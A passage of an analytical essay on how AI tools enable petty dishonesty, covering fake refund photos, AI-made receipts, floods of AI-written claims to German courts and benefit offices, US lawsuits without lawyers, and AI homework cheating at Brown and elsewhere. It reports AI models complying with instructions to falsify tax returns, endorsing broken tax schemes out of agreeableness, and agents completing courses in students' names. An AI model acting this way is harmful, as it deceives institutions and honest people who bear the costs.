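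Spotting a fake picture doesn't always protect the seller. *AI“图”谋不轨乱象频发，电商售后如何堵住漏洞？* (蔡, 2026), an article in the Chinese newspaper Workers' Daily, describes a clothes seller who agreed to refund a buyer if the buyer cut up the unwanted garment. The buyer's picture showed suspiciously neat cuts, and the garment's bow was missing. When the seller pointed this out, the buyer dropped the claim, then filed it again the next day. The seller refused, but the platform refunded the buyer anyway. The article also describes a porcelain seller who received threats after exposing a fake picture. She spent so long gathering evidence and talking to the police and the platform that she added no new stock for several days.

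The same article reports the criminal conviction of a man in Hunan province who used AI to generate pictures of rotten durians and other expensive fruit, claimed more than 100 refunds and resold the undamaged fruit. The goods were worth over 16,000 yuan, or about $2,300. Each claim averaged roughly $23, less than the crab refund, but he ran the fraud as a business by repeating it and selling the goods.

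Reports from other countries are similar but offer less evidence. *AI Refund Scam* (Song, 2026) describes a Los Angeles pizzeria that caught a customer using an AI-generated picture of a burnt pizza to demand a full refund. *Dubai café says customer used AI to fake a food delivery disaster* (Husain, 2026) reports a similar claim about a delivery order. For Britain, *AI Food Fraud* (Clark, 2026) relies on Food Alert, a firm that advises food businesses. Food Alert warns of fake pictures of spoiled food, but its technical director describes a bigger trend, in which guests who are unhappy with the outcome of a complaint send AI-written emails that quote legislation and threaten to involve the authorities. Some of those guests may have real grievances. The emails take up restaurants' time whether or not the complaints are true, so they are better evidence that restaurants are being flooded with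 complaints than that guests are being dishonest.

These cases prove that customers use AI to lie about damage, but they can't be used to estimate how often. Most came to light because the fake was bad or the seller was unusually careful, and nobody knows how many better fakes succeeded. The cases are also weak evidence that delegation makes people feel less guilty, because these customers used AI only to produce evidence and made the claims themselves. Someone who asks for a picture of a burnt pizza knows what it is for. A customer who told an agent to "get my money back" could more easily disclaim responsibility for any lies it told.

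Industry totals are of little help in measuring how much AI adds to refund fraud. Practical Ecommerce's *AI Makes Refund Evidence Easier to Fake* cites an estimate that US retailers processed $849.9 billion of returns in 2025 and that 9% were fraudulent, or about $76 billion. The estimate is from the National Retail Federation, a trade association, and Happy Returns, which sells return services to shops, and it has the usual weaknesses of industry totals. It also covers returned goods, whereas a fake picture is most useful to a customer who wants a refund without sending anything back. AI may well be increasing that kind of fraud without visibly changing the total.

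### Fake receipts and card disputes

Gaetano (2026), in *Use of AI receipts in expense fraud soars*, reports that AI has become the most common way for employees to fake expense receipts, overtaking templates from dubious websites. The method has changed greatly, but those websites had already made faking a receipt easy.

The share of fake receipts made with AI doesn't show whether the total number of fakes has grown. Suppose a company used to receive 2,000 fake receipts a year, all made from templates, and 60% of its fakes are now made with AI. People may have switched to AI for 1,200 of the 2,000, leaving the total unchanged, or AI may have added 3,000 fakes to the original 2,000, raising the total to 5,000. To distinguish between these cases, the company would have to check a random sample of all receipts every year, including those that look fine.

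Replacing templates with AI could still do some harm by making fakes harder to spot. It could also tempt people who would never have looked for a template website but already have a chatbot open for work. An agent that files a whole expense report could give employees a deniability that templates and simple image generators don't. If told to "claim everything I can", it might invent a missing taxi receipt without the employee ever asking for a fake.

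Many false card disputes need no forged document. A cardholder tells the bank that a parcel never arrived, or that she doesn't recognise a payment she did make, and asks for the money back. Banks and payment firms call this first-party or "friendly" fraud. PYMNTS's *False Claims Take a Bigger Share of Fraud Dollars* (2026) reports that false claims made up 4.5% of fraud losses by value in a survey by its research arm, roughly double the share a year earlier. PYMNTS is a trade publisher that sells its services to the payments industry.

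False claims can double as a share of fraud losses without growing in dollar terms. If they stayed at $2.25 million while losses from all other fraud halved from $97.75 million, their share would rise from 2.25% to 4.4%. The survey's headline figure doesn't distinguish this from a real increase, and it doesn't show that AI was involved. A cardholder can already dispute a payment in a few taps, so an agent saves her little effort. The agent would matter more if the shop contested the dispute, because it could keep writing replies after she would have given up. PYMNTS also points out that a bank can catch a false dispute and still lose the money, so better detection alone won't solve the problem.

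### Who pays when sellers stop trusting customers

A pizzeria can't ask a customer to return a burnt pizza, so it has to either trust the customer's photo or refuse the refund. A small rise in false claims can change which option is more profitable.

Suppose the pizzeria delivers 10,000 pizzas a year at $20 each. A hundred arrive burnt, and ten other customers falsely claim theirs did. Refusing all refunds would save the pizzeria $2,200, but the hundred customers with burnt pizzas would order elsewhere, costing it $25 each in future profit, or $2,500 in total, so it pays every claim. If AI pictures raise the number of false claims to 40, refusing all refunds saves $2,800, which is more than the $2,500 in lost profit, and the pizzeria stops giving them. The 30 extra false claims would have cost it $600. Without refunds, the hundred honest customers lose $2,000 and the pizzeria loses their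 business.

The pizzeria could instead add eight cents to the price of each pizza, which would cover all 40 false claims and which hardly anyone would notice. Its competitors can do the same if they face the same problem. But if it is the only one with a generous refund policy, it will attract the cheats, and its honest customers will pay for them. A lawyer quoted in the Workers' Daily article expects Chinese shoppers to end up paying higher prices too, but sellers bear the losses until prices adjust.

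On a large platform, the company that decides whether to believe the customer may not be the one that pays. In the clothing case, the platform overruled the seller and refunded the buyer. The seller said that refusing refunds can bring bad reviews and complaints, which make a shop less visible to shoppers. A platform that sides with buyers can keep them happy at its sellers' expense. It has little reason to investigate fake pictures until honest sellers start to leave, and a small seller who depends on the platform for customers may have nowhere else to sell.

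## Benefit claims, tax returns and other demands on government

A pizzeria can stop giving refunds when too many customers lie, but a benefit office or a court generally has to deal with every request it receives. AI makes these requests easier to write, and most people who use it for this seem to be honest. A rise in honest claims can still help cheats, because the officials who process those claims often also look for false ones and would have less time to do so.

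### How honest claims can shield false ones

Suppose a benefit office has 10,000 staff hours a year and receives 8,000 applications, each of which takes an hour to process. That leaves 2,000 hours, enough for 200 investigations of ten hours each. If 400 applications are false and the investigators pick only false ones, each cheat has a 50% chance of being caught.

If AI agents help another 1,000 eligible people apply, processing takes 9,000 hours, the office has time for only 100 investigations, and each cheat's risk falls to 25%. The expected penalty has halved, even though nobody has become less honest. If AI-written text instead added 15 minutes to each of the original 8,000 applications, processing would take all 10,000 hours and the office couldn't investigate anyone.

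The 1,000 new applicants do no harm by claiming money the law already entitled them to. Their claims do cost the government more, and Britain's DWP bases its benefit budgets on past claim numbers, so a rise in honest claims can exceed the budget. That is a shortage of money and staff, and the office can't fairly solve it by discouraging people from claiming what it owes them.

Agents may well increase honest claims more than false ones. An eligible person applies if the benefit is worth more than the effort, whereas a cheat also has to overcome guilt and the risk of a penalty. If a $100 benefit takes $110 worth of effort to claim, nobody applies. If an agent cuts the effort to $10, every eligible person gains by applying, but a cheat whose guilt and expected penalty together come to more than $90 still does not apply. A surge in applications is therefore weak evidence that dishonesty has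 surged.

### How researchers found 84 surges

Schmitz, Hammond and Chan (2026) conducted the widest search for such surges, or flooding, in *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services*. Their definition of flooding covers requests becoming more complex as well as more numerous, and their definition of an agent includes ordinary chatbots that can search the web.

Researchers looked for services that AI users might be flooding in 12 countries and 13 areas of government, including benefits, tax, courts and freedom-of-information requests. A language model listed possible services for each combination of country and area, 2,288 in total. Other model calls searched for evidence and criticised the results, and a human reviewer made the final decisions. To qualify, a case needed a plausible way for AI to make requests easier, evidence that demand had changed, and an official or reputable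 source that attributed the change to AI. Only 84 cases, in 11 jurisdictions, met all three conditions. Government officials attributed the change to AI in 58 of them, and only outside sources did in the other 26.

The collection can't show how common flooding is, because it includes only services where somebody noticed a change and publicly blamed AI. Officials can often tell when AI has written a long letter but not when it has filled in a form with tick boxes, so some surges have probably gone unnoticed. The data also can't establish what caused the surges, because demand for public services depends on the economy and policy changes too. Only 25 cases have figures on volume over time, and in some of those, volume started rising before ChatGPT's release.

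Schmitz and colleagues argue that any other explanation would have to account for independent mistakes by many sources. But the sources may not be independent, since officials may have heard about AI from one another. And a judge may be able to tell that AI wrote a letter, but not whether the sender would have written one without it.

Requests became longer or more complicated in 90% of the cases and more numerous in 60%, and half showed both changes. In 87% of the cases, the main mechanism was people using a language model to write text with little effort. They generally handled the rest of the process themselves, and the researchers found no sign yet of agents navigating government websites on their own. The dataset therefore mostly describes the use of chatbots, and agents that can file a claim from start to finish may have a different effect.

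Most cases involved ordinary people acting in good faith. In some, individuals lied for personal gain, and a few involved organised campaigns, such as mass challenges to voter registrations. The researchers don't say what share of the requests were dishonest, so their work can't be used to estimate how much petty cheating AI has added.

### German social courts

Germany's social courts hear disputes about benefits, pensions and health insurance. People can represent themselves and rarely have to pay court costs. Anyone who can't wait for a full hearing can apply for a provisional ruling. According to Sozialgericht Duisburg's *Pressebericht 2025* (2026), the court took an average of 1.65 months to issue such a ruling, compared with 13.65 months for a lawsuit.

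Urgent applications to the court in Duisburg rose from 705 in 2024 to 1,080 in 2025, while lawsuits rose by only 10%. The court's president said there were many signs that AI was largely responsible for the jump in urgent applications. Many came from people without lawyers, who increasingly used chatbots to write to the court because their German was poor or because so few lawyers specialise in this field. Their documents were often extremely long, and some cited laws and judgments that didn't exist.

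Other courts report similar increases. Sozialgericht Gelsenkirchen's *Pressemappe 2026* (2026) records a rise of about 42%. A national survey cited in Walsroder Zeitung's *Sozialgerichte* (2026) found that urgent cases in the social courts rose by 47% in 2025. Sell's *Zwischen Ebbe und Flut* (2026) reports that urgent cases against jobcentres, which pay the main benefit for people of working age, rose by 125% in the first seven months of 2026 compared with the same period a year earlier.

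AI is unlikely to be the only cause. The report that Sell discusses suggests that people on low incomes are under growing financial pressure, and a claimants' support group says jobcentres have become much harsher. The newspaper taz reports that Germany has also replaced its main benefit with a stricter scheme. The Duisburg court, where urgent applications about social assistance doubled in 2025, says many of the disputes concerned helpers for disabled children in nurseries, after a regional authority changed how it approved these helpers.

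There is little sign that most of these cases are dishonest, or even hopeless. About a third of the lawsuits that ended in Duisburg in 2025 succeeded at least partly, though only 17% of those about the main benefit did. Across Germany, about a third of court challenges to jobcentres succeeded at least partly, and 51% of successful objections to jobcentre decisions were due to officials' errors or omissions. In Saxony, claimants' success rate in lawsuits decided by a court fell from 23.35% in 2024 to 21.22% in 2025, according to the state's press service, Medienservice Sachsen.

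A large number of hopeless lawsuits would eventually lower these rates. If 300 of 1,000 cases normally succeed, adding 500 that all fail reduces the success rate from 30% to 20%. But lawsuits take more than a year on average to resolve, so the figures don't yet include many of those filed in late 2025. They also leave out urgent applications, where the surge has been largest.

It is also unclear how much AI has slowed the courts. Duisburg closed 8% fewer cases in 2025 than in 2024, but it had 6% less judicial staff time, and cases closed per full-time judge fell by only 2%. It received fewer new cases than in any year from 2016 to 2021, and lawsuits were on average more than a month shorter than the year before. The court seems to have coped in 2025, though the much larger rise in 2026 could change that. In August, the president of the Federal Social Court warned in an interview by Rath (2026),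 *Künstliche Intelligenz vor Gericht*, that the justice system could become blocked.

Judges in these courts don't investigate benefit fraud, so the German figures cover only part of the mechanism in the benefit-office example. Jobcentres, however, have to answer the objections and lawsuits, and objections rose by 31% in the first seven months of 2026. If the same officials also check claims, they will have less time to look for false ones, but the German figures don't show whether this has happened.

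### Dutch property values and Brazilian medical certificates

Dutch municipalities estimate each home's value for tax purposes, and owners can object if they think the figure is too high. Schmitz and colleagues count these objections among their more serious cases of flooding. A successful objection saves the owner money, but the work and knowledge needed to write one used to limit how many were filed.

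A homeowner who says the municipality has overvalued her home isn't lying, even if she is wrong, unless she invents a defect such as a leaking roof. Some of the pressure on Dutch municipalities came from firms that handled objections for owners and collected fees. Such firms were sending template claims in bulk long before chatbots existed, so AI can't be the whole explanation. The Dutch government responded by stopping these firms from collecting fees on certain types of objection, which reduces the incentive to file in bulk while leaving owners free to object.

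The Brazilian case is much closer to petty dishonesty. Some people applied for temporary disability benefit with AI-generated medical certificates. Any who weren't ill were trying to take money they weren't owed. Someone who was too ill to work but couldn't get to a doctor would still be lying by submitting one, though the government might have owed that person the benefit anyway.

The dataset records a change in the complexity of the Brazilian applications but not in their number, so it doesn't show that AI led more people to apply. Schmitz and colleagues don't say how many certificates were false. As with expense receipts, some of the people who used AI might otherwise have forged a certificate another way. The government has introduced AI tools to help detect the fakes.

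### How governments respond

Governments explicitly responded to flooding in 56% of the 84 cases. Schmitz and colleagues sorted most of what they did into three groups.

| Response | Cases | Examples | Effect on honest people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Giving staff AI tools | 21 (25%) | Detecting fake certificates, analysing public comments | Faster service, but a risk of biased or unexplained decisions |
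| Making requests harder | 14 (17%) | Considering fees, blocking some internet addresses | Puts off poorer, vulnerable and less digitally skilled people most |
| Redesigning the service | 13 (15%) | A tool for checking that court case numbers are real | Can make the service easier to use, but large reforms take years |

A government can also cut a benefit or restrict who qualifies for it. This reduces the incentive to apply no matter how capable agents become, but it usually requires new legislation and takes money from people whether or not they used AI.

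Schmitz and colleagues think measures like these will stop most flooding, because such measures worked in earlier surges, but they didn't measure how well the new responses work. They expect governments to rely on fees and other obstacles because these are the quickest to introduce, even though these obstacles shut out some of the people AI had helped to apply.

In the benefit-office example, a fee that put off 1,000 honest applicants would bring investigations back to 200, but those applicants would lose money they were owed. If AI tools instead cut processing time to 45 minutes per application, the office could handle all 9,000 applications in 6,750 hours and still have time for 325 investigations. That would work only if correcting the tools' errors didn't use up the time saved.

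In November 2026, the justice ministers of the German states called for measures against AI-generated urgent applications, possibly including what taz calls a "protective fee". Schebitz (2026), in *Justizministerkonferenz 2026*, also reports that the ministers are considering making applicants pay a contribution. Saxony's justice minister had been considering a fee for lawsuits after courts there received filings of up to 300 pages, according to Die Sachsen News' *Bericht* (2026).

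If a fee for lawsuits discouraged strong and weak cases equally, about a third of the Duisburg lawsuits it prevented would have at least partly succeeded. People with weak cases might be more likely to give up, but so would people with very little money, and many applicants go to court because a jobcentre has stopped paying them. A fee also would not shorten the filings of those who pay it. The Neue Richtervereinigung (2026), a judges' association, notes that courts must check AI-written arguments carefully and that claimants may wait longer as a result. It suggests an online service to help people make their applications. This could produce shorter filings that stick to the relevant facts, without a fee.

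Limits on individual users make more sense when one person creates most of the work. beck-aktuell's *Mein Justizpostfach* (2026) describes a man who sent more than 180,000 pages through Germany's online justice mailbox before a Berlin court stopped it. A limit of a few hundred pages a month would have prevented this without affecting most users.

### Americans who sue without a lawyer

The number of people suing without a lawyer in US federal courts has risen sharply since ChatGPT's release in November 2022. *The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026) analysed about 2.8 million civil cases filed between 2008 and 2025, excluding prisoners' petitions. People without lawyers brought 11.33% of the cases before ChatGPT and 16.94% afterwards. Their share had been almost flat for years, then began to rise by about three percentage points a year.

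The average number of such cases rose from 4,152 a quarter to 6,423, but the total number of civil cases grew by only about 3%, partly because fewer people sued through lawyers. TechRound's *AI gave everyone a lawyer now the courts are drowning* quotes Minnesota's chief federal judge calling the trend an "existential threat" to federal courts. The small increase in total cases gives little support for that claim, though cases without lawyers may be more work for judges.

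Cohen-Sasson scored 12,842 complaints, the documents that start a lawsuit, for signs of AI drafting. The complaints came from two categories in which self-representation had grown quickly. The score measured how uniform the sentences were, how varied the vocabulary was, and how often words typical of AI writing appeared. Some people naturally write this way, so Cohen-Sasson subtracted the share of high scores among complaints from before ChatGPT. That left about 14% of later complaints with clear signs of AI drafting, not counting those written on standard court forms. The share of people who used AI is probably higher, since the score would miss anyone who only asked a chatbot for advice.

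Complaints that looked AI-written cited more legal authorities, but judges dismissed them more often. Among cases that had ended, the dismissal rate was 61.1%, compared with 53.6% for other complaints written without a form. Their cases were also more likely to end before the defendant had answered. Plaintiffs won 6.4% of these cases that reached a clear judgment, compared with 8.4% for the others, but there were too few judgments to tell whether this difference was real. Many recent cases were still open, so all these rates could change.

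A dismissal doesn't mean that the plaintiff lied, because courts also dismiss cases when they lack jurisdiction or when the plaintiff stops pursuing them. Habitual litigants don't seem to be behind most of the complaints that looked AI-written. People who had not appeared before in the data filed 79% of those complaints, compared with 70% of the rest. AI-style writing wouldn't be a good reason to reject a complaint. A court that rejected all such complaints would throw out 39 in every 100 that would otherwise have escaped dismissal.

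Because the study compares periods and types of writing, it can't show that AI caused either the rise in lawsuits or the poorer results. People with weak cases may find it harder to hire a lawyer and so be more likely to use a chatbot. Even if AI doesn't improve anyone's chances in court, it could help more people win by helping more of them to sue.

### A chatbot for property tax appeals

There is better evidence that AI leads people to make lawful claims on the tax system. Holz, Perez-Truglia and colleagues (2026), in *Taxpayer Behavior in the Age of AI*, recruited 645 households in Dallas County, Texas, where owners can appeal if they think the county has overvalued their home. All the households could use a website with instructions and evidence about their property, and a randomly chosen half could also ask a chatbot for help.

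The chatbot raised the share who appealed without a human agent from 41.4% to 50.5%, even though people with the chatbot spent longer on the website. They spent about 17 minutes there, compared with 12 for the others, according to an online summary of *Taxpayer Behavior in the Age of AI*. The chatbot seems to have helped mainly with judgement, such as deciding which nearby homes made the best comparison. For an unfamiliar form, the skill required may be a bigger obstacle than the time.

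The increase was smaller among less-educated owners, ethnic minorities and people with cheaper homes, though the sample was too small to measure these differences precisely. If the pattern holds, AI will increase honest claims most among people who were already better placed to make them. The researchers sent out 45,200 invitations and studied only households that chose to take part, so the effect on a typical homeowner could be quite different.

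*Artificial Intelligence and Tax Behavior* (Holz, 2026), the public registration of the experiment, describes the invited households as people who "could legally reduce their taxes" by appealing. An owner could use the same kind of chatbot to describe damage that didn't exist, but the researchers weren't testing for that, so the experiment doesn't show how AI affects dishonesty.

### Tax advice, avoidance and evasion

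The most direct evidence of how an AI responds when asked to falsify a tax return still comes from the laboratory tax game, in which models usually declared no income when told to cheat fully. Because the game was a simple task given to older models, it doesn't show how a current agent would respond if the decorator gave it his bank statements and asked it to leave out the $600 cash job.

Chatbots can also produce false returns that nobody intended. For NerdWallet's *What AI Gets Right (and Very Wrong) About Taxes*, three staff members asked three chatbots the same seven questions, and the chatbots made assumptions about who was asking and what they wanted. If an agent wrongly assumes that the decorator uses his phone only for work, the decorator may deduct too much. He is dishonest only if he notices the error and signs the return anyway.

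Some people will ask an agent to find legal ways to pay less tax. *Can LLMs Identify Tax Abuse?* (Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme, 2025) tested this with 36 known US tax schemes. Given the relevant law, the taxpayer's circumstances and the goal, OpenAI's o1-preview produced a workable scheme 11 times and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 7 times. One of o1-preview's schemes appeared to be entirely new. Both models date from 2024, and today's models are probably better at this.

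Many such schemes lie between clearly lawful avoidance and evasion. Blair-Stanek and colleagues distinguish a "viable" scheme, which has enough legal basis that a taxpayer who discloses it may escape penalties, from a "correct" one, which would survive in court. Someone who reports every fact truthfully but relies on a doubtful reading of the law hasn't made a false statement, even if she hopes nobody will check. She would be evading tax if she misdescribed the transactions to make the scheme fit.

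Models may lead people across this boundary by being too agreeable. The researchers altered each scheme so that it would no longer work, then asked newer models whether it was still viable. OpenAI's o3 accepted 12 of the 36 altered schemes, Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 14 and Claude Sonnet 4 accepted 20. A taxpayer who trusted such an answer would underpay because of bad advice, and an auditor would struggle to distinguish her from someone who knew the scheme would fail.

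The schemes in the test involved things like trusts and foreign owners, so a decorator would have little use for them. The researchers say that tax-minimisation schemes cost the US government more than $600 billion a year, but the figure they cite is the IRS's tax gap, which covers far more than such schemes. If agents do make lawful avoidance available to ordinary people, the government will lose revenue without anyone lying, and it will have to change the law to stop this. The researchers have shared all 36 schemes with the IRS but published only five, partly to keep the rest from people who want to avoid tax.

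### Counting false claims made with AI

Official estimates of tax and benefit losses group mistakes and lies by what people misreported, such as earnings or savings, not by whether they used AI. The German courts don't keep statistics on AI-written filings. According to a Bundestag document, members of parliament asked whether such filings were also increasing outside the social courts. The federal government replied that it knew people were using AI but had no concrete findings on a current increase.

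DWP might learn more by comparing kinds of fraud than by asking the claimants in its yearly sample whether they had used AI, because people who had used it to lie would have a reason to say no. If agents increase cheating mainly by making it easier, false medical certificates and detailed accounts of invented illnesses should grow faster than simple omissions, such as an undeclared partner. If omissions grew just as fast, that would point to another cause, such as people feeling less guilty about lying or less afraid of being caught.

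## Coursework and exams done by AI

Universities can measure AI cheating by testing the same students again under supervision, which a benefit office can't do. When an economics professor at Brown University did this in spring 2026, the class average fell from 96% to 48.6%. Coursework is also where agents save people the most effort, because a student who decides not to cheat still has to write the essay, while forgoing a false refund claim takes no work. Students who cheat therefore gain time as well as a grade. Cheating harms people who are hard to identify, such as classmates, future employers and the student herself.

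### What agents can do for a student

A committee at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) reported in August 2026 that AI can produce credible answers to almost any written assignment in the university's undergraduate curriculum, including essays, proofs, science problems and code (MIT, 2026). The committee reached this judgement after five months of meetings and surveys, and its report includes no test results. Kästner (2026), in *How I changed teaching after AI managed to do all my homework*, recalls that around 2021 an early language model passed the reading quizzes in his software course without seeing the assigned papers. Five years later, agents could do every assignment he set.

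Some American students now have AI agents complete whole online courses for them. IT之家's *智能体成“逃课神器”* (2026), a Chinese summary of a New York Times report from 10 August, describes agents that log in to learning platforms, take the quizzes, play the lecture videos, write the essays and join class discussions in the student's name. The developers of an agent called Einstein advertised a similar service, according to 404 Media's *What’s the Point of School When AI Can Do Your Homework?* An engineering professor quoted in Svrluga's *An Ivy League professor suspected AI cheating* (2026) says AI could finish a semester-long course in about two hours. These reports don't show how many students use agents this way.

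AI agents rarely refuse to do students' coursework. ChatGPT, Gemini and Grammarly, which IT之家 lists as the tools students use most, will write a whole essay. A model usually lacks the information to determine whether the course allows this.

Moral cover probably matters less here than in the dice experiments, because a student who tells an agent to complete her course can hardly claim she didn't know what it would do. Students at MIT said they were most tempted to hand work to AI when they feared missing a deadline, and a dean at Brown told The Brown Daily Herald (*After AI cheating concerns, economics professors see in-person exams*, 2026) that most violations are split-second decisions under pressure. Both accounts suggest that saving time is a large part of the attraction.

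### The Brown economics exam

Roberto Serrano had taught at Brown for 34 years without giving a take-home exam. In December 2025 a gunman killed two students there and wounded nine other people. Some students were still too traumatised to sit in a classroom, so Serrano let his advanced economics class take a closed-book midterm at home. *‘Humanity has chosen to become idiots’* (Gioino, 2026) reports that 40 of the 86 students scored 100, although he had made the exam harder than usual.

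He and his graders then put the questions to ChatGPT. For a problem with a short, direct proof, it produced a convoluted argument that also appeared in dozens of students' answers. The Brown Daily Herald also reports that students who often studied together had handed in identical exams and lost points on the same questions.

Serrano told the class that the final would be in person. Eighteen students dropped the course and another nine didn't come to the exam, according to TechSpot's *Professor's chart exposes the scale of AI cheating in college exams*.

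| Exam | Averages in earlier years | Average in spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Midterm | 65–80%, in person | 96%, at home |
| Final | Never below 65% | 48.6%, in person |

Nineteen of the 59 students who took the final failed it. Three who had scored 100 on the midterm got zero, according to The Decoder's *Grades dropped from 96 to 48 percent*. The best student scored about 95 on both exams, and only one student improved, from 55 to 59. Serrano discarded the midterm and made the final worth 80% of the grade.

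A student who had earned 100 on the midterm honestly had little reason to avoid a second exam, but Svrluga reports that 22 of the 27 students who left (81%) had perfect midterm scores. That leaves 18 perfect scores among the 59 who stayed (31%).

Part of the drop has other explanations. According to The Next Web's *‘We cannot choose to become idiots’*, the course usually attracted a small, strong group, but this time enrolment roughly tripled, probably because the syllabus promised take-home exams. Suppose 30 of the 59 students were as good as the usual group and averaged 70 on the final. The class average would be 48.6 if the other 29 averaged about 27. Weak newcomers could account for much of the low average on the final, but they make an average of 96 on a harder midterm even more surprising.

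Serrano says it is "basically impossible" to explain the data without massive cheating, and he is very likely right. Students had unlimited time at home and three hours for the final, and some may have done badly because sitting in a classroom still frightened them. But neither the time limit nor fear explains why dozens of them chose the same roundabout proof.

The scores can't show how many students cheated, though, or how much of the cheating involved AI. Identical exams may come from friends working together, and anyone taking a closed-book exam at home can open a book. An honest student could also lose 30 points on a timed exam covering material she hadn't learned well, so TechSpot goes too far when it infers from the chart of scores that only two students probably worked without AI. Since Serrano had never given a take-home exam before, nobody knows what the average would have been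 without ChatGPT.

Brown's disciplinary committee asked Serrano to file a separate complaint about each student, with a copy of the exam. He called this ridiculous, but the committee had a point, because strong evidence that most of a class cheated is much weaker evidence against any one student. His change to the final avoided the problem by making the earlier cheating nearly worthless, so he didn't have to prove who had cheated. It also took good midterm marks away from students who had earned them.

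### How common AI cheating is

Surveys from the first year of ChatGPT showed no jump in cheating. Denise Pope and Victor Lee of Stanford University had been surveying American high-school students for years, and typically 60–70% admitted to some kind of cheating in the previous month. In 2023 the share was about the same or slightly lower. But the tools of 2023 could do much less than today's agents.

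In spring 2024 a group of American research universities surveyed undergraduates about AI. Kapoor (2026), in *The largest study of AI use by undergrads is in*, reports that about two-thirds used generative AI and that at least 9% of those users, or about 6% of everyone who answered, said they had cheated with it. Gioino cites a 2026 figure of 47% for Harvard seniors surveyed who admitted to cheating. The two figures are weak evidence of any change over time, because the Harvard figure isn't limited to cheating with AI and comes from a single university.

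All such surveys miss students who lie about cheating or don't answer. Their results also depend on what students count as cheating, which varies with the rules of each course.

Disciplinary records don't rely on students confessing to cheating. In 2025 the Guardian collected figures from British universities and found that proven cases of AI misconduct had risen from 1.6 per 1,000 students in 2022–23 to 5.1 a year later. Proven plagiarism fell from 19 per 1,000 to 15.2, slightly more than AI cases rose. These figures suggest that students switched from copying text to generating it, but AI use is harder to prove than copying, so total cheating could have risen a lot without showing up in them.

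Records also include people who weren't dishonest. Gecker (2025) reports a large rise in AI violations at Carnegie Mellon University, often by students who hadn't realised they were breaking a rule. Records omit cheating that nobody pursues. If the Brown committee never upholds a complaint against an individual, Serrano's class will add nothing to the university's count.

Comparing supervised with unsupervised work avoids both problems. Greenfield (2026), in *Student AI use is fuelling grade inflation*, describes a study by Igor Chirikov of the University of California, Berkeley, which according to The Decoder covers more than 500,000 grades at a large Texas university. After ChatGPT's release, the share of A grades rose by 13 percentage points in courses with a lot of writing and programming. The rise was 16 points larger in courses that weighted homework heavily than in courses that relied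 more on supervised exams. If AI had mainly helped students learn, grades should have risen in the exam-based courses too.

This is the best evidence that AI does much of the work behind students' grades, but it can't distinguish cheating from AI use that a lecturer allowed. Students also did better at home than in exam rooms long before AI, so only a change in that gap is informative.

Cheating has clearly changed form. It has probably also grown, since friends and paid essay writers could hardly have produced such a large shift in grades. The size of the increase is unknown. Measuring it would require a survey that asked similar students the same questions every year, alongside supervised tests of the same material.

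### Why AI-text detectors can't prove cheating

An AI detector uses a text's style to estimate how likely it is that AI wrote it. OpenAI released one in early 2023 that, in the company's own tests, caught 26% of AI-written texts and wrongly flagged 9% of human-written ones. At those rates, if AI wrote a tenth of the essays checked, about three-quarters of the flags would be wrong. OpenAI withdrew the detector within six months.

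AI detectors' mistakes can also fall mostly on one group. In 2023 Weixin Liang and colleagues at Stanford ran seven detectors on 91 essays that people had written for an English test for non-native speakers. On average, the detectors classed about 61% of these essays as AI-written, but they made almost no mistakes on essays by American schoolchildren. A likely reason is that people writing in a second language use simpler and more predictable words, and the detectors tended to class such writing as AI-written.

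Detectors have changed since then, so those rates don't describe current detectors. MIT says some are now reasonably accurate on text written entirely by AI. They are unlikely to detect that a student used AI to write an outline or edit a section, and they may still wrongly flag non-native speakers and neurodivergent students. Students can also use software that removes the signs of AI from a text, so detectors may mainly flag students who are careless or honest.

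Even an accurate detector would be poor evidence in a disciplinary hearing. When software finds plagiarism, anyone can compare the essay with its source. A detector gives only a score, and an honest student has no way to show that it is wrong. The committee that hears misconduct cases at MIT doesn't accept a detector's result as sufficient evidence.

Vanderbilt University turned off its AI detector in August 2023. It had submitted 75,000 papers to the software's maker the year before, so even the company's claimed 1% error rate could have meant about 750 false accusations. By October 2026, other universities had also lost confidence in detectors, and AFP's *Grappling with 'homework scams,' US universities shun AI detectors* (2026) described a general move away from them.

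A record of how the student wrote the essay is more useful. If the file's history shows that 2,000 words were added within a few minutes, the lecturer can ask why, and the student may have a good explanation, such as having drafted the text in another program.

### Who loses

Students who cheat with AI may be the first people harmed by it. The Decoder describes a study that followed more than 26,000 Chinese school pupils for 30 months. Six months after pupils began using AI, their homework scores had risen by 18% and the time they spent on homework had fallen from 64 minutes to 45, but their exam scores had fallen by 20%. Losses on entrance exams eventually reached 18–24%. Pupils chose when to start using AI, and those who were losing interest in school may have started sooner, which would make AI look more harmful than it is. Still, the study suggests that pupils got less practice. Lost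 learning is a net loss because nobody else gains the knowledge that the pupil misses.

AI doesn't always have this effect. UMass Amherst reports on an experiment in which one section of an economics course, with 29 students, could use AI with guidance and had to disclose it, while another section, with 28, couldn't use it. Exam scores did not measurably differ. Groups this small could hide a moderate effect in either direction, but probably not a drop as large as the Chinese one. How students use AI may therefore matter more than whether they use it.

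When grades depend on rank, cheating with AI lowers the grades of honest classmates. The Brown Daily Herald reports that many economics classes at Brown give an A to the top 30–40% of students. In a class of 100 with 35 A grades, if 20 students cheat to move from a B to an A, 20 others drop to a B, and none of them can tell that cheating was the cause. If the number of A grades isn't fixed, nobody drops, but the class has 55 A grades and employers learn less from an A. Money can also affect rank, since some students at MIT spend $200 a month or more on the most capable models, which many others can't afford.

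Serrano told Gioino that if Brown keeps producing mediocre graduates, the market will eventually find out that "the Brown label is not what it used to be". The same mechanism weakened the freelancers' written proposals. It would hurt honest graduates most, because they need the degree to set them apart. Graduates of online courses are most at risk, since an employer can't tell whether the student or an agent took the course.

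This is a prediction, and Serrano gives no wage or hiring figures to support it. A good test would compare graduates of universities that grade mainly on homework with graduates of similar universities that grade mainly on supervised exams. If degrees have lost value as signals, the pay advantage of high grades should have shrunk more at the universities that rely on homework. A general fall in graduate hiring wouldn't be enough evidence, because employers may be giving junior work to AI.

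Employers can also protect themselves. MIT notes that many already care more about how applicants do in interviews and on company exercises than about their grades. This limits the damage but wastes time. If ten companies each spend an hour testing the same applicant, they spend ten hours learning what they could all have read in a reliable transcript.

### Permitted use and poor assignments

Some people object that much of this isn't cheating. In a student newspaper's survey at MIT in autumn 2025, over half of the undergraduates who responded said they used language models to complete coursework. But rules differ between courses there, and students often find them unclear. A committee proposes a standard menu of policies, from unrestricted use to a complete ban. It admits that a ban on AI outside class is hard to enforce and can lead to false accusations.

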